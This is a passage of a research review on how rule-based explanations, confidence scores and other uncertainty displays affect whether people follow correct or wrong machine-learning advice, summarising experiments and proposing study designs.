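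The system's errors came from misplaced thresholds. For example, the correct rule called for a higher dose above 26°C, but the system used 31°C, so it could miss the need for a higher dose on a 28°C day. People who saw the rule were shown this wrong threshold as if it were exact. But the past cases also persuaded people, although they contained no explicit threshold, so the result doesn't show that the rule's firmness misled them. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected the past cases to be more persuasive than the rule.

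People who follow wrong advice more often may also follow correct advice more often, so their decisions won't necessarily get worse. Someone who followed four more correct suggestions and two more wrong ones would make two more correct decisions out of 30. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of this size. The explanations were also written by hand, so they were probably clearer than those an algorithm would produce.

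*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), which tested explanations of business process forecasts, gives less reason to think that rules persuade people. Rule-based explanations did not significantly change how often people agreed with the forecasts or how confident they felt in their decisions. Explanations that showed the importance of each feature may have reduced agreement when the forecasts were less accurate. The finding on rules differs from van der Waa and colleagues' result, but the tasks also differed, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

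Explanations might reduce over-reliance if they made wrong answers easy to spot. For example, if a program marks a route through a maze, checking whether the route runs into a wall takes a person less effort than solving the maze alone.

Rules seldom make answers this easy to check. If a rule classifies a patient as high risk because she is over 70, a doctor can check her age but needs other knowledge to tell whether the classification is right, such as the knowledge that exposed the flaw in the rule about pneumonia patients with asthma.

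### A rule's length and content

People find some rules more convincing than others, even when the rules look equally certain. For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim showed online workers pairs of rules, usually a short one and a longer one with similar coverage and training precision. The workers, who did not see these figures, rated which rule was more plausible on a five-level scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

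The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments from 258 people on 158 pairs. The table shows the correlation (Kendall's tau) between rule length and preference. A tau of 0 means no relation, and positive values mean people tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Tau | Tau after questions about "and" |
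|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People found longer rules about mushrooms and cities more plausible, while length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents and films. One possible reason for the preference is that people misunderstood "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually invites people from either group, not only those who belong to both. A reader who interprets a rule about "European capitals and Olympic host cities" the same way will think the second condition adds cities, when it removes some.

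Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with new workers, who first had to pass a test that included questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. However, the share of workers who failed the test rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the test may have selected more careful workers as well as corrected a misunderstanding.

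Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that Linda, a woman with a history of political activism, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But preferring a longer rule is not necessarily the same mistake, because adding a condition can make a rule more precise. The Titanic rule "if 3rd class, then died" is right for 75% of the people it covers, and adding "male and adult" raises this to 84%.

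The preference for longer rules could still lead people to the less reliable rule. Longer rules come from larger searches, so when two rules have the same coverage and training precision, the longer one is likely to be less precise on new data. This probably matters little for mushrooms, because many rules about them are almost always right. The experiment used only ten pairs of mushroom rules, and the short rules often relied on a single feature such as odour. People may have chosen the longer rules because they doubted that smell alone could identify a poisonous mushroom, rather than because they prefer long rules in general.

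These experiments can't show whether people trust rules too much, because workers had to compare two rules, and someone who believed neither could still prefer one. The instructions also warned workers that the rules might be wrong.

Earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues review suggests that people can even trust a rule less because it is short. In a study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. They preferred a statistical model that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, with a weight for every feature. This is one of the few comparisons between rules and another kind of model, but the statistical model also gave the experts more information, so its form may not explain their preference.

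A rule's content can affect how people judge it far more than its form does. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a set of nested rules that used race and gender to classify defendants as risky or not risky for bail decisions. One rule, for example, classified African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. Lakkaraju and Bastani then generated a second set that imitated the first set's decisions but replaced race and gender with features that experts considered relevant, such as prior jail time and missed court appearances.

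Lakkaraju and Bastani presented the second set to experts in law and criminal justice as an explanation of a system they could not see. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when shown this explanation than when shown its actual rules. If 9.8 is a ratio of two percentages, no more than about one in ten trusted the system when they saw the actual rules. Both sets consisted of equally firm if-then statements, so firmness can't explain the difference, and it didn't stop the experts from rejecting rules they found objectionable.

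The false explanation was possible because features overlap. Suppose a model classifies everyone in one ethnic group as risky, and the members of that group are exactly the people who live in a certain district. The rule "if from that district, then risky" then agrees with the model in every case without mentioning ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can mislead in this way even when it agrees with the model perfectly. However, their experiment measured whether experts found a system acceptable, not how often they thought it was right. An expert could reject a discriminatory system while believing its predictions were accurate.

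### Reading too much into a model

Someone who understands a rule correctly may still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a decision tree that predicted the risk of disease. The others saw explanations of logistic regression, which combines weighted features in an equation.

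Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the tree or equation itself, a chart of how important each feature was, a map of how two features affected a prediction, and a description of what would have to change to alter the prediction. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to tell. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the importance chart showed that a feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

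People were right about what an explanation contained 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the chart, 53% for the description of changes and 50% for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what was missing. They did best with the description of changes, but even then only 39% noticed that they could not tell. Many also assumed that the first question in a decision tree concerned the most important feature, which isn't necessarily true. Readers of a rule list could presumably make the same mistake about its first rule.

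Participants who saw explanations of the equation had about 1.4 times the odds of recognising missing information as those who saw explanations of the tree (95% interval roughly 1.0 to 1.9). This estimate combines all four kinds of explanation, three of which did not show the tree or equation directly. Among participants who saw the tree or equation itself, the odds ratio was about 1.8, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 3.4, so there may have been no difference. The models also differed in more than form, since the tree used three features and was 77% accurate, while the equation used seven and was 81% accurate.

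People who misread an explanation tended to be more confident than those who recognised its limits. The difference was significant for the importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. Part of the difference may come from the test's design, because someone who was merely unsure could choose "cannot infer", which counted as correct, and would report low confidence. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unconfident people chose this answer more often and found only a small difference.

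None of the statements were about how often the model was right, so the experiment shows that people over-interpret explicit models but not that they overestimate the models' accuracy. Someone who thinks a rule shows why an outcome happens may also expect the rule to be right more often, but the experiment did not test this.

### Testing firmness on its own

A more direct test would change only the wording of the explanation and keep the same model, prediction and feature. One group could read "high risk, because the patient is over 70", and another "high risk, because risk rises with age and this patient is 74". Both explanations are short and neither gives a probability, but only the first suggests a sharp threshold at 70. If people in the first group thought the prediction more likely to be right, or followed it more often when it was wrong, the threshold would be the likely cause.

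Such a test would need many participants. Suppose people follow wrong advice 50% of the time with the gradual wording and 60% of the time with the sharp wording. If each person judges one case, researchers would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking each person about several cases would reduce this number.

A similar test could compare "then died" with "then probably died" to measure the effect of an unqualified conclusion. But "probably" is itself a simple uncertainty annotation, so this would test the annotation as much as the bare rule.

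## Experiments that attach annotations to rules

Only one of the experiments below compared the same rules with and without annotations. People preferred rules with a higher percentage but showed no sign of considering how many cases the percentage was based on. Three later experiments measured how often people follow advice, which is closer to real use, but did not make this comparison.

### Film rules with and without numbers

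In their third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues used 32 pairs of learned rules that predict whether a film has good or bad ratings. They chose films because paired film rules differed more in coverage and training precision than paired rules about mushrooms, cities or traffic accidents. Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada judged which rule in each pair was more plausible, on the same five-level scale as before. One group saw only the rules, and another also saw each rule's coverage and training precision. Each group of 40 workers gave 160 judgments in total.

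One of the pairs looked like this:

| Rule | Films covered | Correct | Training precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| If in English, then bad | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| If in English and released in 2010, then bad | 55 | 29 | 53% |

The second rule's lead, only 0.7 percentage points before rounding, is almost no evidence that it is more precise. If one of the 29 films had had a good rating instead, the second rule's precision would have fallen to 51%, below the first rule's. The 95% intervals are about 49% to 55% for the first rule and 40% to 65% for the second. If all precisions were equally plausible beforehand, the second rule has about a 54% chance of being more precise.

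The next table shows how strongly workers' preferences followed the differences in precision and coverage, again measured by Kendall's tau.

| Difference between the rules | Tau, figures hidden | Tau, figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Training precision | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Coverage | −0.07 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.24 means that when two judgments about different pairs of rules are compared, ignoring ties, the rule with the bigger lead in precision got the stronger preference about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a tau of zero. Precision had a moderate influence once workers could see it. Neither result for coverage differed significantly from zero.

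If two rules cover about the same number of cases, the one with the higher training precision is usually the better choice. Workers could not identify it from the bare rules, so the annotation gave them useful information. But they seem to have relied on the annotation just as much when it was based on few cases.

Fürnkranz and colleagues plausibly conclude that showing the precision caused the change in preferences, but they did not assign workers to the two groups at random. They took the group that saw bare rules from their earlier experiment on rule length and recruited the other group separately. Workers in the United States gave about half of the judgments in each group, so the groups were at least similar in location.

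The result for coverage is less certain than it looks. Its reported p-value implies a 95% interval for tau of roughly −0.25 to 0.09, so workers probably did not value coverage as much as precision, but they may have valued it slightly. The true interval is probably wider, because each worker gave several judgments, which were not independent.

The trade-off between precision and coverage could also have hidden a preference for coverage. Adding conditions to a rule tends to raise its precision and lower its coverage, so workers who preferred precise rules would often have chosen the rule with lower coverage, even if they gave coverage some weight. Fürnkranz and colleagues correlated precision and coverage with preference separately, so their results can't show what workers would have done with two equally precise rules.

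The experiment also covered only one subject, film, and the workers were not experts in it. They chose between rules instead of using them, so the experiment can't show whether the figures would have led them to follow a rule less often when it was wrong.

### Strength without weight

Fürnkranz and colleagues attribute the result to insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to overlook how much more reliable a figure is when it comes from more cases. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1971. Griffin and Tversky later argued that people give too much importance to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. For a rule, strength is its training precision and weight is its coverage.

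A simple calculation shows how a rule's observed precision and the number of cases behind it should combine. Suppose the rule's true precision is either 60% or 40%, with equal probability at first. Each case the rule gets right multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each error divides them by 1.5. If the rule is right on 4 of 4 cases, the odds that its true precision is 60% are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. If it is right on 12 of 20 cases, it has made eight errors, and the odds are again 1.5¹²⁻⁸ = 1.5⁴. The two records are equally strong evidence for the higher precision, even though one would be reported as "100%" and the other as "60%".

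Kliegr and colleagues predict that readers of learned rules will make this mistake. They point out that even psychologists who know statistics make it, which suggests that professional analysts would too.

If they are right, showing training precision could increase over-trust in narrow rules. The danger is greatest for learned rules, because narrow ones often reach high percentages by luck. Suppose a rule marked "100%" is right 68% of the time, the average in the simulations by Možina and colleagues. A reader who would guess 75% without the number and 95% with it would be off by 27 points instead of 7.

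The film experiment tests only one step of this process. It shows that people found a rule more plausible when they saw that it had the higher percentage.

### Possible remedies

Kliegr and colleagues suggest replacing percentages with frequencies. Instead of "confidence = 80%, support = 10%", a reader would see that 100 films match the rule and that the rule classifies 80 of them correctly. They cite psychological research in which people made fewer errors of judgment with frequencies, but say that their proposals still need to be tested on machine learning.

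The film experiment was a partial test. Its annotations used almost the same wording to give the number of matching films and the number of correct predictions, but they also gave the percentage. Workers showed no clear preference for rules with more coverage, so adding frequencies to a percentage was not enough. Frequencies alone might work better, because workers could no longer compare two percentages at a glance. But readers might then compare 518 correct films with 29 and ignore how many films the rules got wrong.

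An interval would put strength and weight in the same annotation. The two film rules would read "52% (49–55%)" and "53% (40–65%)", which makes it much clearer that the second rule may be worse. But an interval calculated from the training cases will still make a rule chosen by a large search look too good. Readers may also misunderstand the interval, for example by thinking a wide one means that the rule's precision varies from film to film.

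Another option is to remove conditions that add little precision. In the example pair, adding "released in 2010" raises the training precision by less than one point and excludes 940 of the 995 films. An algorithm could delete that condition before anyone sees the rule, so the reader would not have to weigh the gain in precision against the loss of coverage. The film experiment tested neither intervals nor rules shortened this way.

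### Whether readers notice uncertainty unaided

Annotations would matter less if people could tell from an explanation when a model was unsure. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested this by asking 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 others to decide whether a review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. The researchers chose some cases where the model was fairly certain and others where it was not, but did not tell participants which were which.

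People who saw an explanation then said whether they thought the model was very confident.

| Task | "Very confident" when the model was certain | "Very confident" when it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 84% | 78% |
| Reviews | 86% | 78% |

The explanations thus gave people very little sense of the model's uncertainty. For the reviews, they also made people more likely to agree with uncertain predictions. One type of explanation listed the ten most important words for each possible rating, with their weights. It raised the odds of agreement to 2.7 times those without an explanation, which would increase a 40% agreement rate, for example, to about 64%. When the model was certain, the word lists made no significant difference.

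Cau and colleagues call these explanations "deductive" because they present a general connection between features and a conclusion. But they were lists of weighted words or, for the digits, computer-generated sentences, not learned rules with conditions and a class. The results suggest that people need to be told about uncertainty, but they don't show how well an annotation on a rule would tell them.

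### Rules next to a confidence score

A second experiment used real rules and did tell people how confident the model was. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, 2023) asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to decide whether to buy or sell shares. A model predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next seven days. Everyone saw a price chart, the prediction and a confidence score, and received a bonus for each correct decision.

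Each participant made four decisions, one without an explanation and one with each of three kinds of explanation. The first kind showed similar days from the past, and the second showed how much each market indicator had contributed to the prediction. The third was a rule with a threshold for each indicator. A column next to the rule's conditions showed how much precision the rule would lose if each condition were removed. This column is a kind of uncertainty annotation, but no participant saw the rules without it.

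Cau and colleagues reported agreement mainly as a logistic regression. Converting its coefficients into percentages shows how often people followed the model.

| Explanation | Wrong advice, low confidence | Wrong advice, high confidence | Correct advice, low confidence | Correct advice, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 63% | 46% | 39% |
| Similar past days | 48% | 53% | 46% | 39% |
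| Contribution of each indicator | 52% | 41% | 33% | 46% |
| Rule | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

Without an explanation, people followed wrong advice much more often when the confidence score was high than when it was low, but with a rule, they followed it about equally often in both cases. Perhaps a low score made people cautious, but a rule gave them a reason to follow the advice anyway. If so, an annotation that reduces over-trust in a prediction shown alone may not work as well next to a rule.

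The evidence for this is weak. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 46 decisions, so it could easily be off by 14 points. At low confidence, the difference between 37% without an explanation and 55% with a rule was not statistically significant. People with no explanation also followed confident advice more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because of chance or the particular stocks and days.

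The confidence score also couldn't help participants decide which advice to follow. The model was right about 71% of the time on past data, but for the experiment, Cau and colleagues picked equal numbers of right and wrong predictions at each confidence level so they could compare reactions to correct and incorrect advice. A prediction with 80% confidence was therefore no more likely to be right than one with 30%, and the experiment can't show whether an accurate score would have improved decisions.

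Decisions were close to chance. When the model's confidence was high, people were right 50.5% of the time when shown a rule, 52.5% when shown the indicators' contributions and 43% when shown similar past days. When it was low, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4%. Cau and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the model is confident. But with accuracy this close to 50%, it is hard to tell whether this would help people if the score were informative.

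### Loan decisions with several percentages

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no help from the model. The other five saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four of these five groups also got an explanation, which for one group was a rule from Anchors, shown with its precision and coverage.

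People in this group had to interpret several percentages. The rule's precision was normally at least 95%, the minimum Cau and Spano had set, but precision here measures agreement with the model, not accuracy. A rule marked 95% could therefore appear next to a prediction with 20% confidence, from a model with 83% accuracy. The model was right on only five of the eight applications that counted (62.5%).

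The confidence score was misleading as well. The model was right about two of the four applications with high scores and three of the four with low scores. The low scores ranged from 9% to 43%, so on a yes/no question, anyone who read them as the model's chance of being right should have chosen the opposite answer. A person who did this, and followed the model when the score was high, would have made three correct decisions out of eight, compared with five for someone who always followed the model. Cau and Spano acknowledge that they used uncalibrated scores.

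People responded to the confidence score. Their odds of agreeing with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. The following rates are averages of the results for individual applications, across all kinds of explanation.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 88% | 57% |
| Followed wrong advice | 79% | 72% |

When the confidence score was low, people followed correct advice 31 points less often, but wrong advice only 7 points less often. They were therefore more cautious, but mostly about correct predictions. However, the two columns describe different applications, and only one application combined low confidence with wrong advice, so the differences may come partly from the applications themselves.

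Overall, people made the right decision 52% of the time, but would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had always followed the model. Neither the rules nor the other explanations significantly improved accuracy by the standard Cau and Spano had set. The effect of the confidence score on agreement also didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. In written comments, 12 people found the rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were unclear or lacked reasoning.

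Cau and Spano also checked whether people who enjoy demanding mental tasks made better use of the explanations. They found no significant difference in accuracy between people who scored above and below the median on a questionnaire about this. It would therefore be risky to assume that annotations will work for readers who like to think carefully.

Everyone who got a rule also got its precision and coverage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of these figures from the effect of the rule. If these participants had followed more wrong advice than those who got no explanation, the cause could have been the conditions in the rule, the "95%" next to them, or both.

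### A trial that would answer the question

None of these experiments both randomly varied a rule's annotation and measured how often people followed the rule when it was wrong. Such a trial could give four groups the same rules and cases. One group would see the rules alone, and the others would see them with a percentage, a percentage and the number of cases, or an interval. Participants would also need some information that the rules don't use, so that they had a chance of spotting errors.

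The trial should include broad and narrow rules with the same training precision. If people neglect sample size, they should follow more of the narrow rules' wrong predictions when shown only a percentage than when shown no annotation. A useful count or interval should reduce the number of wrong predictions they follow without making them reject more correct ones.

Such a trial needs many decisions if the annotations are accurate. A rule that is right on 80% of new cases is wrong on one in five, so researchers would need about 2,000 decisions to observe 400 in which the rule was wrong. The stock and loan experiments avoided this problem by including extra errors, but that made the displayed confidence scores misleading. Using rules that are right on only 60% of new cases would reduce the number of decisions to about 1,000 while keeping the annotations accurate.

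## Experiments with confidence displays on other models

Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty displays on single predictions from models other than rules, such as language models, image classifiers and price formulas. People usually respond to the number next to a prediction, but it improves their decisions only if it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones, which it didn't do in several of these experiments.

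### Confidence scores

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people considered eight claims each. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. All participants saw the score and could open two documents the model had based its verdict on, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group got no further explanation, another read why the model had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was more or less certain.

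The table shows how often each group used the model's verdicts.

| Explanation | High score | Low score | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 44% | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 66% | 50% | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 58% | 46% | 71% | 32% |

Across all groups, people used 63% of the verdicts with high scores and 47% of those with low scores. Favoring high scores didn't help them, because Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that high-scoring verdicts were wrong as often as low-scoring ones. The right choice was to use a correct verdict or decline a wrong one. A person who used every high-scoring verdict and no others would have chosen right half the time. Participants did so 69% of the time, probably because they read the documents. They said the documents had informed 68% of their decisions and the score 31%.

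The scores were also hard to interpret. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. The model classified this as false with 31% certainty. The verdict was correct, because a windmill on a good site can generate that much energy within three years. As with the low scores in the loan experiment, anyone who read 31% as the chance of being right would be misled.

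No group worked without the score, so the experiment can't show whether the score made people use fewer wrong verdicts. The results on trust are also unclear. Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43), but they also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups hardly differed in trust or in their use of verdicts, so at least one of these results is almost certainly a reporting error. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study in a doctoral thesis, which therefore doesn't provide independent confirmation.)

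In another experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), the participants knew far more about their task. They were 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two of the systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Overall, when a team and a system disagreed, the system's confidence score was little better than chance at showing which was right.

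Teams working with the systems still did better than the teams or the systems did alone. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time. But when one system repeated a team's own mistake, the team missed a correct suggestion from the other system 64.5% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams more likely to abandon wrong answers. Every team saw scores, so this experiment can't show whether the scores also helped.

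Medical experts may also agree with wrong predictions even when they see an uncertainty score. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The model was wrong about six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six.

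| Uncertainty score | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3 |
| High | 0 | 3 |

An expert who rejected every prediction with a high uncertainty score would have avoided three errors, but a low score did not indicate whether a prediction was correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores alone are not enough to prevent overconfidence. The experts' errors are consistent with this, but the study had no group without scores, so the scores may have prevented many errors or none. With only five experts, even the 40% rate of agreement is a rough estimate.

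Other wordings may work better than a percentage. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed fewer wrong answers when a language model began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

### Distributions

A confidence score gives only a degree of certainty, while a distribution also shows which other values are plausible. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested several distributions with 190 people, half of them online workers and most of the others students and researchers. For each of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, participants estimated the monthly rent, saw a model's prediction and then revised their estimate.

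One group saw only the prediction. The other four also saw a curve of possible rents with the prediction marked at its mean. The four curves, one per group, were a narrow bell (standard deviation $80), a wide bell (standard deviation $250), a lopsided curve and a curve with two peaks.

People who saw a curve gave final estimates that were, on average, $49 closer to the model's prediction than those of people who saw none. People who saw the narrow curve came closest, but those who saw a wide or two-peaked curve were also closer than those who saw none. The differences among the five groups were not quite significant (p = 0.07). How much people revised their estimates didn't differ significantly either, so some of the $49 may reflect differences in their first guesses.

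Moving towards the prediction makes little sense when the curve has two peaks, because the true value is unlikely to be near the mean. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a car that will almost certainly sell for either $17,000 or $23,000. A model that predicts the mean, $20,000, predicts an unlikely price. If the owner knows that the car has a hidden fault, the best estimate is probably $17,000. Someone who understood the curve might therefore agree less with the prediction.

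The experiment can't show whether the curves made people more accurate, because the apartments were hypothetical, McGrath and colleagues made the curves by hand, and they awarded bonuses as if the model's predictions were the true rents. But the narrow curve, which brought people closest to the model's predictions, fit the model's past errors worst and was probably too narrow. In three practice cases, participants learned that the model had been wrong by $84, $40 and $510. With the narrow curve's standard deviation of $80, an error of $510 would be more than six standard deviations from the mean, which should almost never happen.

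The 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning seemed to distinguish between the curves. They revised their estimates most when they saw the narrow curve, and about as much with the other curves as with no curve. People who take the width of a distribution into account would be expected to respond this way, but only nine of the 52 saw the narrow curve.

A different display can have the opposite effect. McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Müller in which people were less willing to follow a model's forecasts of hospital beds for Covid-19 patients when the display made its uncertainty more prominent. Agreement may therefore depend partly on whether people see a curve as a warning or as a sign of careful modelling.

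### Track records

Reporting a model's past performance is another way to show how far people can rely on it. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a game where participants managed a bread shop. Each day, they decided how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 rounds, an algorithm suggested a quantity, and they could adopt it or keep their own. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others.

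One group saw only the suggestions. Another also saw a running total of the algorithm's profit next to their own. At the end, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 7.

| | Trust, steady demand | Trust, variable demand | Suggestions followed, steady demand | Suggestions followed, variable demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 4.7 | 3.5 | 40% | 50% |
| With running profits | 5.2 | 4.5 | 41% | 55% |

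People who saw the running profits trusted the algorithm more, but they didn't follow its suggestions significantly more often. Most people would have earned more by following more of them, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. Under variable demand, people trusted the algorithm less but followed it more often than under steady demand. A display's effect on trust therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour.

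A running total of profits could help because it averages out good and bad days, while single outcomes can mislead. When demand varies between 50 and 950 loaves, an order of 500 misses demand by 225 on average, compared with 25 when demand is steady. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the algorithm by these daily misses, although its purpose was to maximise profit over time. However, they recruited the group with running profits four months after the others instead of assigning people to it at random, so differences between the groups may partly explain the difference in trust.

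The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' experiment also had to judge AI systems by their record. On some questions, a system could answer for its team before the players saw the answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute the system to stop it from answering. They muted a system less when it had recently done well, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points than they would have without muting. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than was ideal, often after the team had lost points to wrong answers.

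In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to compare models that recognise handwritten digits. Everyone compared a pair in which the first model was 99% accurate on one dataset but only 80% on another, while the second scored 95% and 90%. They trusted the second model more, as Newen and colleagues had hoped, because the first seemed to have memorised its data.

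About half of the participants then compared two other models with equal accuracy, using a map of each model's uncertain digits. They preferred the model whose uncertain digits were badly written to the one whose uncertain digits were clear. The preferred model also had far fewer uncertain digits, so people may have liked it because it looked more certain. When asked, 36 people said they had considered the amount of uncertainty and 29 said they had considered whether it made sense. If the amount matters more to people, they could trust a model that correctly flags many doubtful cases less than one that flags too few.

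Overall, the maps did not improve people's satisfaction or trust compared with accuracy figures alone. Newen and colleagues call a small difference in mistrust significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the 5% threshold they had set. Participants only rated the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether either display would have changed their decisions.

### Uncertain measurements

A model can also be wrong because of inaccurate inputs. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied explanations that show how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. In one example, a wine's alcohol content adds 2.5 points to the model's rating. If the alcohol measurement could be off by one percentage point, this contribution is uncertain too.

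Researchers tested two ways of handling uncertain measurements in a model's explanations. One displayed the uncertainty of each contribution. The other made the explanation depend less on uncertain measurements, which cut the contribution of alcohol from 2.5 points to 1.3 and increased those of more reliable measurements. Displaying the uncertainty improved people's understanding and trust, but they took longer to decide and their decisions were no better. Reducing the role of uncertain measurements improved both trust and decisions. Readers may therefore benefit more from an explanation that already accounts for uncertainty than from one that leaves them to account for it themselves.

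### When a display can help

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. The studies tested many kinds of help, not only confidence displays. The help improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts don't account for the size of the studies or their effects, but they make it risky to assume that additional information will help. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so they reveal little about experts.

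A simple calculation shows why the same display can help in one setting and do harm in another. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its cases and 60% of the time on the other half, or 75% overall. A person without the model is right 70% of the time on both halves. If accurate confidence scores show which half a case belongs to, the person can follow the model on the first half and their own judgment on the second, and will be right in (90 + 70)/2 = 80% of cases.

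The next table compares this with two situations in which the same strategy fails.

| Situation | Always follow the model | Follow only high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores, person right in 70% of both halves | 75% | 80% |
| Scores unrelated to the model's errors | 75% | 72.5% |
| Accurate scores, person right in 85% of the first half and 55% of the second | 75% | 72.5% |

In the second row, the model is right 75% of the time at every score, so a low score is no reason to reject its prediction. In the third row, the scores are accurate, but the person is even less accurate than the model on the cases that are difficult for the model. A display can therefore improve on always following the model only if its scores vary with the model's accuracy and the person is more accurate than the model on some low-scoring cases.

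The scores should also be calibrated, so that people can tell when to use their own judgment instead of the model's. In the calculation, the labels "high" and "low" would be enough if people knew that their own judgment was better in the low cases. But if the model were right in 72% of the low cases, the same label would lead them to replace its answers with their own slightly less accurate ones. A calibrated percentage would let them compare the model's accuracy with their own, provided they knew how often they were right.

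The quiz questions gave people a good chance to contribute because their writers deliberately used subjects in which humans and AI systems had different strengths. Participants in the rent experiment had less to add because they saw only each apartment's size and number of bedrooms, though those who had lived in the area could also use local knowledge. McGrath and colleagues didn't tell participants which facts the model used, so they could not know whether it had already taken into account what they knew.

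Uncertainty displays may also help more when the consequences of a decision are clear. McGrath and colleagues cite a game by Roulston and colleagues in which players used snow forecasts to decide when to salt roads. Players earned more when they saw error bars, but explicit probabilities brought no further improvement. In a farming game by Greis and colleagues, players also earned more when weather forecasts showed uncertainty, and a simpler display worked better than the full distribution. In such games, players who know what each mistake costs can work out how much risk to accept, as with the treatment thresholds for the stroke list.

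Even a useful confidence score won't help people who ignore it. In pilot sessions for the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, and participants often read only the documents. The researchers then asked participants whether they would use the model's verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. Participants paid more attention to the model after these changes, but in the main experiment they still said that the score had informed fewer than a third of their decisions. A form that asks doctors to record whether they know anything that makes a prediction less likely might work better than a percentage alone, but none of these experiments tested one.

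### From single predictions to rules

An annotated rule gives people less information than a score for each prediction, because it attaches the same number to every case it covers. Different rules in a list can have different numbers, but this may not help much if one rule covers most cases. In the Titanic list, the rule for adult males gives three-quarters of the people the same probability.

Suppose a historian who can't see the outcomes can correctly judge who survived for 70% of the people under each line. The annotations show that only the line for women and children in third class is worth overruling, because the label there is right for 58%. Overruling it would make the historian right about 171 of those 244 people instead of 141, and would raise accuracy over the whole list from 79% to 80%. The annotation would not help the historian with the adult men, whose survival rates differed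 by class.

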